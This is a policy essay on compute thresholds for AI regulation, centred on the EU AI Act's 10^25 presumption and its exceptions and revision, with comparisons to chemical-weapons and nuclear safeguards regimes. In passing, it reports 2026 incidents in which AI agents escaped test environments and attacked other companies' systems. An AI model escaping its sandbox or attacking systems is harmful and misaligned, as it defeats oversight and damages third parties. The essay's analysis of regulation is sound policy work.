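A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may send arguments against the classification along with its notice to the European Commission. Under the Act, these arguments can succeed only in exceptional cases, and the developer has to supply the evidence. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results or forecasts from smaller training runs. It can also concede the capabilities and argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission warns in its guidelines that safety measures don't support this second argument, because the risk still exists if the developer has to manage it.

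The Commission then applies a demanding test: whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers benchmark scores and how far the model is above the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations has an easier task than one whose model used 10^26. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still bring the model back into the class later.

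In principle, winning such a case should get easier every year, because the standard rises with the leading models and a model just above 10^25 falls further behind it. Meta would have a good case today for Llama 3.1 405B, the false positive among the twelve models compared earlier.

Developers have little incentive to try, though, because the duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and its guidelines set no deadline for the decision. If a developer sells a model for a year and waits six months for an answer, it has to comply for half of the model's commercial life, and by then it has done most of the expensive testing. It also has to tell a regulator that its new model isn't among the best, which may conflict with its marketing. A deadline of, say, 60 days would make the procedure more useful.

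The Commission handles exceptions more simply at its lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, which exceeds the threshold but falls outside the rules because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. Companies compare their models with the published examples and don't need a formal decision. This approach is reasonable when a wrong answer has minor consequences.

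### Bringing a model into the class

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Recital 113 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, describes these alerts as an addition to the AI Office's monitoring.

Some designations correct a breach. If a developer crosses 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, and the duties apply from when the model met the standard. The developer may also be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

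The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The annex also covers the kinds of content the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach among businesses and registered users. For a model designated this way, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer.

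The annex gives no weights to these criteria and, apart from a presumption about business users, sets no cutoffs for them. The Commission can therefore respond to almost any kind of dangerous model, but a developer can't predict what it will decide. DeepSeek-V3 shows how the criteria might apply. Its training compute was a third of the compute threshold, which counts against designation. Its size, the amount of its training data, its strong test results and its very popular chatbot count in favor. I think an official could have defended designating it in early 2025 if the powers had been in force.

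A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again every six months if the Commission keeps the designation in place. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires each request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons". A developer should be able to do this easily if rivals have overtaken its model, since their better results are new.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. But the duty to notify depends on numeric thresholds until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A leading model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore be in the class under the Act's wording while its developer has no duty to notify, so in practice the Commission has to find the model itself.

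### Whether anyone has used either route

There is no public sign that the Commission had designated a model or ruled on a developer's arguments by early December 2026. On 25 November, the Commission described its enforcement so far in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentioning requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic but no designation or qualified alert. The panel's members were appointed only in June 2026, so the alert procedure had by then existed in practice for about five months.

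The other evidence supports the same conclusion. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the first actions are always requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests of August 2026 asked some developers about safety and outside testing, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Those questions concern how developers carry out their duties, not which models belong in the systemic-risk class.

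In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating models. This is the most telling evidence because it suggests that the Commission made a deliberate choice and was not only slow to start.

A developer could still have made a rebuttal privately by sending its arguments with a notice, and the Commission could have answered by letter. The Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, but if a model were missing from it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had won an exemption, failed to notify or stayed below the threshold. The Commission should publish how many arguments it receives and accepts, even if it has to keep the details confidential.

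There are fair reasons for the delay. The Commission's enforcement powers are new, and developers of models released before August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply. The autumn's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems, were also more urgent than a dispute about classification.

Still, officials need good information to use their discretion well. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies were already required to report serious ones. If officials miss incidents at the few developers they supervise most closely, they are unlikely to notice a capable model from a company that has told them nothing. For now, the EU applies its threshold as a simple trigger and has not used the exceptions.

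### A ban in words and tonnages for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it covers even chemicals invented after the treaty was drafted.

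No inspectorate could check the purpose of every toxic chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. It adds a category for large plants that make other organic chemicals, because such plants could switch to making weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

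| Chemicals | Examples | A site must be declared above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulphur mustard | 100 g a year, for a research laboratory | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent) | 1 kg a year | 10 kg |
| | Other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| | Precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
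| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also caps the total amount of these chemicals that a state may hold for permitted purposes at one tonne. The other figures only determine what must be declared and routinely inspected. A factory that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics has nothing to declare and breaks no rule. If it makes the phosgene to fill shells, its government violates the convention whatever the amount, even though the factory produces too little to be subject to routine inspection.

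The ban also covers the use as weapons of chemicals that are outside the schedules and so not routinely checked. Chlorine is the largest example. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year, partly to treat drinking water, and it appears in no schedule. OPCW investigators have nevertheless attributed several chlorine attacks to the Syrian government, which could not defend itself on the grounds that chlorine was unlisted.

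Novichok nerve agents were also missing from the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack still violated the convention, but it would not have if the convention had banned only the listed chemicals. Governments agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to Schedule 1, which improved declarations but didn't change what was forbidden.

The wording also has a weakness, because governments can disagree about what a permitted purpose covers. Law enforcement is one such purpose, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. More than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether such use was lawful before a conference of the convention's members decided in 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of this kind is inconsistent with law enforcement.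 A tonnage limit would not have settled the question, because the dispute was about purpose.

A member can investigate activity below the thresholds by demanding a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The power is strong on paper, but no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state does the accuser political harm, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses it. After the attacks in Syria, governments relied on special investigative teams instead.

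The chemical ban and the AI Act thus have a similar weakness: officials rarely use their power to examine cases below the threshold. A chemical weapons programme that escapes inspection is still a crime, and its owners have to hide it from everyone, whereas a developer whose model escapes designation can legally carry on in the open without performing any of the systemic-risk duties.

### From uniform criteria to the State-level approach

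In Iraq, nuclear inspectors learned the limits of numeric criteria. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors could have met every goal for the declared fuel and still missed the programme.

That year the IAEA introduced its Safeguards Criteria, a uniform list of the inspection activities required at each type of plant. Larrimore recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that a new head of safeguards had ordered the list in 1987 to make inspections more consistent worldwide. Larrimore, the project's technical secretary, defends the criteria against complaints that they were inflexible. But he concedes that they suited states that wanted to keep their obligations and were "not enough"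 for states suspected of breaking them.

The agency's board responded by approving stronger measures in 1995 and the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. From 2004 the agency used the term "State-level concept" for planning inspections around a country as a whole.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how staff draw up a State-level approach, the plan for a single country. They begin with objectives shared by all states with the same type of agreement. For most states, these are to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Staff then analyse the paths by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, set technical objectives for those paths, and choose inspections and other checks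 to meet those objectives.

If two states have identical power reactors but only one has a plant that can separate plutonium from spent fuel, uniform criteria would require the same visits to both reactors. Under a State-level approach, inspectors could visit the spent fuel less often in the state without the plant, because that state would first have to build one in secret. They could spend the time saved checking trade records, satellite images or environmental samples for signs of a secret plant, which no number of reactor visits would reveal.

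The agency continues to use the numbers. It says that checking the accounts of nuclear material in the field remains central to its work, and Larrimore notes that it still applies the Safeguards Criteria in some states. Inspectors also still use the significant quantity (SQ) to help decide how large a loss to look for.

### The objection of unequal treatment

Russia argued against the State-level concept from 2012, and other governments, including Brazil and Iran, also had doubts. Uniform criteria let any state check that it is treated the same as other states. If officials instead weigh each country's circumstances, they may favour friendly countries or rely on tips from a rival's intelligence service. Russia had little to fear for itself, because it has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections only under a voluntary agreement, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

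The factors the agency considers give its judgment some substance. Most are technical, such as what a state's nuclear plants can do and how good its own accounting system is. Another is the "nature and scope" of the state's cooperation with the agency. Officials might therefore hold it against a government that it refused a visit, even if it had the legal right to refuse.

In its 2014 reply, the IAEA promised uniform processes and better-defined procedures so that it would treat all states with the same type of agreement consistently and without discrimination. It said the approach gave neither the agency nor states new rights or obligations. It would consult each state about its plan, especially inspections on the ground. The approach was meant to let inspectors concentrate on technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". The agency also needed to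 save effort because the amount of material under safeguards had grown by 14% in five years.

This answers part of the objection. Equal treatment can't mean equal numbers of visits when countries have such different nuclear industries, and Larrimore's phrase "differentiation without discrimination" is fair. The record up to 2014 was also reassuring. The agency had put customised approaches into effect in 53 states, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol and received the agency's most favourable conclusion. Discretion had mostly led to lighter inspection for states with good records, and nobody could show that it had led to harsher inspection for unpopular states.

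The reply gives outsiders no way to check it. Each State-level approach is an internal document, so a government can't compare its own treatment with anyone else's. A uniform process can also produce different results if two officials weigh the same facts differently. The agency could test this by asking two teams to draw up an approach for the same state independently. If their plans differed greatly, the procedures would need more work. Publishing the average difference would be a better response to Russia than another assurance, and it would reveal nothing about any one country.

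### The small quantities protocol

A purely numeric exemption caused trouble of a different kind. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered a small quantities protocol to states with very little nuclear material. It suspends most of the inspection agreement, and about a hundred states have had one. In its original form, a state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a plant such as a reactor and stayed within limits that included:

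- 1 kg in total of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material, with uranium weighted by its enrichment
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The exemption made sense for a small country with a few hospital sources and perhaps some uranium samples, where inspectors would have wasted their time. But the limits for natural uranium and thorium are each a full significant quantity (SQ), so a state could hold almost that much without routine inspection.

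Worse, the original protocol also suspended the state's duty to report how much material it had and the agency's routine right to inspect. The agency had no good way to verify that a state was below the limits on which the exemption depended. A state could also build most of a reactor without giving notice, because it did not have to inform the agency until six months before nuclear material entered the plant.

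The board tightened the protocol in September 2005, shortly after Saudi Arabia signed the original version. Under the revised text, a state must report all its nuclear material, inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant, and accept inspections. States that have or plan such a plant no longer qualify. The board left the quantity limits unchanged but made the exemption safer by restoring the means of checking it, which probably helped more than halving every limit would have.

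States had to accept the new text one by one, because each protocol is part of an agreement with a particular government. In 2014 the agency still distinguished between protocols based on the old version and the new. Saudi Arabia, which was by then planning power reactors, kept its original protocol until it asked to end it in 2024. A drafter who grants a numeric exemption should still require at least a short annual report and keep a right to visit, since these are a very small burden for an honest party.

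### When the number becomes the duty

Iraq's programme had shown that inspectors could meet their targets and still fail at their task. The literature on safeguards culture, the shared habits and assumptions of inspectors, operators and governments, offers an explanation. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace how the agency came to confuse the purpose of its safeguards agreements with a technical objective for inspectors. The purpose was to confirm that states weren't using nuclear material for weapons, and the technical objective was to detect the diversion of material from declared plants.

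Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. To make this goal usable, the IAEA restated it as the ability to detect the removal of one significant quantity from a given plant. Staff then worked out every plausible way to remove that much from each type of plant and turned the results into inspection procedures. Each step was reasonable, but by the end an inspector could judge whether a state was keeping its promise by checking whether one plant's accounts balanced.

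According to Bytchkov and Carlson, an inspector's professional culture before 1991 consisted largely of knowing the criteria and associated procedures. Governments and plant operators learned the same habits, since they also knew from the criteria what to expect. The newer approach is more demanding for everyone. An inspector has to judge whether a state's declarations are complete as well as accurate, and much of the relevant evidence can't be quantified.

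Another part of the explanation is that the Safeguards Criteria were used both to carry out inspections and to evaluate them. Larrimore reported in 1996 that they were working well for both purposes. But an organisation that uses one list for both will get good marks whenever it follows the list, even if the list omits something important.

The agency probably missed Iraq's programme less because of its culture than because its inspectors had little access to undeclared buildings, few outside sources of information and no encouragement from governments to be more inquisitive. The 1991 criteria put existing habits into writing, but they came too late to have caused the failure. I think the lack of access created the gap, and culture helps explain why so few people noticed it.

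Something similar may be starting in AI regulation. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes the two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. It calls one the "compute threshold condition" and defines it as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The name refers to the number, but the definition is the Act's qualitative standard. This may be a harmless simplification, but a developer who learns the law from that page could easily conclude that compute is the standard and capability is only the reason for it.

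To catch this confusion before it does damage, a regulator could ask staff and developers how they would treat a leading model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. Someone who answers only that the model is below the threshold has begun to treat the threshold as the duty itself.

### Choosing between the number and a person

As a working rule, the number should trigger scrutiny, and only a person should be able to end it or assign blame. Crossing a threshold should be enough to require a report or an inspection, without anyone having to show grounds for suspicion, but staying below it should never count as proof that a party has met its obligation.

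| Decision | How to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | By number | Parties need to know in advance |
| When a routine inspection is due | By number | An inspector can call a visit late without accusing anyone |
| How to divide inspections among parties | By judgement, above a fixed minimum | Circumstances differ, but nobody should escape all checks |
| Whether a case above the line may leave | By judgement, within a deadline | The party has the evidence and a reason to produce it |
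| Whether a case below the line belongs inside | By judgement | A party below the line has no reason to come forward |
| Whether a party has broken its duty | By judgement, with written reasons | Intent and context matter, and a mistake is serious |

An outright ceiling is a partial exception. If a state exceeds its one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 chemicals, the excess is a breach, and people should decide only whether the measurement is right and how to respond. Such limits suit cases where even a small excess is hard to explain innocently.

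Cases below the threshold need the most deliberate effort, because the AI Act and the chemical convention both show how easily officials leave their power to judge such cases unused. A regulator can use that power routinely by examining a random sample every year. Suppose 200 AI models are just below a threshold and ten of them belong above it. If a regulator tests 20 at random, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Running a single benchmark on each, at the cost ceiling that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, would take up to $20,000 and 60 working days. Officials should also test any models they already have reason to suspect, but the random sample matters more for judging the threshold because it can reveal cases that nobody suspected.

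## Revising the number as technology changes

If a regulator tests models just below its threshold and finds several that belong above it, the threshold needs to be lowered. Rising spending may be a reason to raise it, because more spending pushes ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms may be a reason to lower it, because they let capable models stay below. Within three years, these trends can justify two thresholds more than a thousand times apart, depending on the threshold's purpose.

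### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. Instead of extending past counts, they estimated how much computing the whole industry would do and divided it among models:

- They projected that total AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
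- They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
- They assumed that each year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
- They divided the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of it, and those up to ten times smaller again took about 9%.

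They then drew models at random from each size range until that range's compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range covering 90% of the simulations in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
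| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

On these medians, about 22 new models crossed the EU's threshold in 2025 and about 48 will do so in 2028, more than doubling the yearly caseload. The American threshold of 10^26, which no known model had reached in 2023, would cover 81 models in 2028.

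The forecast for 10^25 is probably too low. Kumar and Manning worked from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. The list misses few models near the frontier but many smaller ones, and a model trained with 10^25 operations will be small by 2028, when their median forecast is that three models will have passed 10^28.

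Kumar and Manning also ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they based their assumptions on the same years. Later counts are a better test. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median but within the range.

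Other forecasts are far less precise. Erben and colleagues predicted the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ran from 25 to 2,007. A regulator can't hire staff based on so wide a range, so it would do better to plan for a moderate number of models and arrange in advance to borrow experts if more arrive.

None of these figures is a count of the models that the EU must supervise. Some developers offer their models only outside the EU, and it isn't clear that every image or video generator counts as general-purpose. But companies that heavily modify existing models may add cases that the forecast leaves out.

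Whether the growing number of models above the threshold is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If the EU wants to supervise the most advanced models, as the AI Act's wording suggests, most of the 165 models will be a distraction by 2028. If it is worried about a fixed level of danger that begins at around 10^25 FLOP, all 165 matter and the regulator needs more staff.

### The same capability with less compute

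Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how this changes the compute needed for a capability that initially took 10^25 operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
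|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest rate, a threefold reduction each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. That is less than four times the EU's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. With a sixfold reduction each year, the model would fall below that threshold by 2026.

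At the fastest rate, a single A100 chip could then do in less than two days what once took 53,000 of them a week. Nobody has reported progress on that scale, so the highest estimates probably describe a short burst of improvement or a narrow set of tasks, and a regulator shouldn't extend them over several years.

Pairs of models show why the estimates differ so much. In each row below, the later model was at least as capable overall as the earlier one. The last column is calculated from the compute figures, several of which are third-party estimates.

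| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Reduction in compute | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Kimi K2 | 28 months | 7x | 2.3x |
| Falcon 180B | Llama 3 8B | 7.5 months | 5x | 14x |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5 months | 12x | 50x |

The shorter comparisons probably exaggerate progress. If Falcon's developers used their compute poorly, a well-trained rival would look like a large advance even if the state of the art had hardly moved. The longest comparison probably understates progress, because Kimi K2 was clearly better than GPT-4, not just equal to it. All three later models are also known for their efficiency, so they aren't a fair sample. Threefold a year seems a reasonable minimum for planning, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

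Researchers could get better evidence from ablation studies, which measure what one improvement contributes by retraining a model without it, but these are expensive at the scale of the leading models. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for such studies themselves. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a rate measured over the past few years may be a poor guide to the future.

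Suppose that 10^25 was the right threshold in 2023. A regulator would have to raise it about fourfold a year, to 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026, to keep it at the same distance from the largest training runs. To keep it at the same level of capability, the regulator would instead have to lower it at least threefold a year, to 3.7 × 10^23 or less. These results differ by a factor of more than 1,700, and leaving the threshold at 10^25 serves neither purpose well. The regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a number.

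The case for lowering the limit is stronger for a ban on large training runs, because a developer that can build a dangerous model below the limit may do so legally. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, accepts that they can't keep lowering the limit forever. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, no government could monitor all the relevant chips.

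Barnett also considers restricting research that makes training more efficient, so that the threshold goes out of date more slowly. This would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres, because researchers can move abroad and states may refuse to open secret laboratories to inspectors. It would also be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Such a restriction might suit a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be out of proportion for a rule that requires tests and paperwork.

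### Capability that the total misses

Raising or lowering the number assumes that a unit of training compute produces roughly the same kind of progress wherever a developer uses it. This was a fair assumption when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI, pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text, then accounted for 90–99% of training compute.

Developers now use a growing share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training of this kind and spends longer on each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on competition mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI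 hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its developer published more about it. The model scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The EU's total includes this later training but counts every operation equally. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, while another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for pre-training alone. The rule exempts the first model and covers the second, although the first is probably better at solving problems.

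The Commission could give reinforcement learning more weight. If each reinforcement learning operation counted ten times, the exempt model's total would be 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. But nobody knows the right weight. It depends on the quality of the pre-trained model and of the reward models, which grade answers during training. The right weight may also change quickly. Epoch AI reports that compute for this kind of training has grown about tenfold every three to five months. That growth can't outpace developers' budgets for long, and the gains from each operation may shrink once the easiest improvements are used up.

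Epoch AI concludes that updating the threshold would be enough if the only change were more efficient pre-training, but probably isn't enough while the training process itself is changing. It wrote the article with members of Google DeepMind, a developer covered by the EU's rules that might welcome doubts about the threshold. The test results still support the argument. The argument is also moderate, since Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to come from the developers that spend the most on compute.

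A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it work on each one for longer. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters to write each token, with about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10^13 operations. If the model first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about a hundred times as many, but the number of operations counted for training wouldn't change.

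Even the longer answer uses very little compute by regulatory standards. The model would have to write more than a billion such answers to use 10^25 operations. A threshold for the total compute spent on running a model would therefore mostly measure how many customers the model has, and could miss one person using it for a single dangerous task.

Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24 because the model uses more computation on each answer. Its training compute would fall below existing thresholds. Erben and colleagues reply that these techniques are mostly used downstream, after the developer has finished, and so fall outside rules for developers. This reply is only partly convincing, because developers themselves sell the same model with several settings for how much computation it uses per answer.

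Tools raise similar difficulties. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much more capable programmer by connecting it to files and other software, without further training. Regulators can deal with both problems by testing a model with its usual tools and at the highest effort level available to customers. The tests would then measure the capabilities customers can actually use, which compute does not measure.

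### Reviews, relative thresholds, indexing and expiry dates

The most familiar way to keep a number current is to review it on fixed dates. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, looking at how many models the threshold covers, how much the newest ones have improved, and what is known about efficiency. Since the largest training runs roughly double in six months, the regulator should choose a number that will still make sense at the next review. It should also publish the range it expects for later periods, because a training run can take two to six months and a developer needs to know the rules before starting one.

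Companies could time their releases around the review dates, or disclose only the facts that favour the threshold they want. A breakthrough could also come the day after a review. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert staff, who could respond at any time, though developers would have less certainty. A sensible compromise would be to publish the evidence every six months and normally change the number at most once a year.

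A relative threshold adjusts automatically as technology changes. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. The regulator would update the reference model every three months. They also tried narrower and wider margins.

| Margin below the largest model | Median number of new models a year, 2025–2028 | 90% range across those years |
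|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| 10 times | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| About 32 times | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The medians barely change from year to year, which suits an office with a fixed budget, but the caseload in any one year is much less predictable. With the tenfold margin, an office staffed for 15 models might receive 35. In the historical data, the same rule covered 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

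A more serious objection is that a relative threshold can exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and tests show that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A year later the largest model takes 2 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. The rules no longer cover a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, although better algorithms probably make it more capable than the first.

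This would be acceptable if society had learned to protect itself in the meantime. Erben and colleagues note that a capability may become less risky as defences improve, sometimes with the help of other AI models. But defences against a biological weapon may take much longer to build than a larger model does. A regulator using a relative threshold should therefore keep the duties on any model that has failed a safety test, and extend them to new models that perform as well on that test.

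A relative threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may want to keep secret. If the threshold is always a tenth of that size, anyone who reads the threshold can calculate the size of the run. A leading company could also raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a very large run, or keep it low for its rivals by staying silent. Using the average trend among several large developers would reduce both problems.

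Automatic indexing raises the number by a formula fixed in advance, which avoids the need for current information. American merger law has worked this way since 2005. The deal size at which companies must notify the government started at $50 million and rises each year with national output, reaching $126.4 million in 2025. By contrast, Congress and the Treasury have left the threshold for reporting cash transactions at banks at $10,000 since the early 1970s. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since then, and banks now file about 20 million of these reports a year.

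Indexing works well for monetary thresholds because governments measure prices and output carefully, and a small error does little harm. Compute grows much faster and less evenly. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and raises it fourfold a year, but the largest runs grow only 2.5-fold. After three years the threshold would be 41% of the largest run and exempt several models it was meant to cover. An index based on spending or chip performance would also leave out efficiency gains, which are the main reason for lowering the number.

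An expiry date forces the authorities to act, because the number stops applying unless they renew it. But they may miss the deadline and leave a gap, or renew the old number without reviewing it. The American law behind export controls expired in 1994, but this didn't prompt the fresh decision it was supposed to. Apart from a short renewal in 2000–01, successive presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

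A safer design would replace the number with a fallback at the deadline instead of removing it. For example, a law could lower the threshold for requiring cheap tests by two thirds every year unless the regulator publishes reasons for another figure. Officials who did nothing would then face complaints from newly covered developers, which would give them a strong incentive to carry out the review on time.

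### Who can change the number

The European Commission can revise the EU AI Act's threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act, a measure by which the Commission itself amends technical parts of a law. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an update, though these are usually reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions.

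Most of the political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update that September, and preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

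In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

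The legislature amended the AI Act that summer, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission's AI Office presented a review of technological developments to an advisory forum in November, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review could be useful evidence for a revision, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a delegated act, and the threshold was still 10^25.

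Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present number covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The regulator could then examine those 24 much more thoroughly.

However, capable models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 already fall below 10^25, and a higher threshold would leave out others too. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can designate such models individually, but it has given low priority to the criteria for doing so. It should work on designation first, because raising the general threshold will be much less risky once the Commission can reliably find and designate efficient models.

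The Commission also has practical reasons to wait, including plenty of other unfinished work. A timeline of the *AI Act* from the European Parliament's research service notes that, by October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. Raising the threshold soon after AI agents had attacked other companies' systems would have looked like a retreat, while lowering it would have angered the governments that wanted it higher. Leaving the number unchanged offends fewer people, although its effect still changes every year.

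Temporary numbers can last for the same reason. When the US Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, it kept the temporary figure of 10^26 from the 2023 order. President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule.

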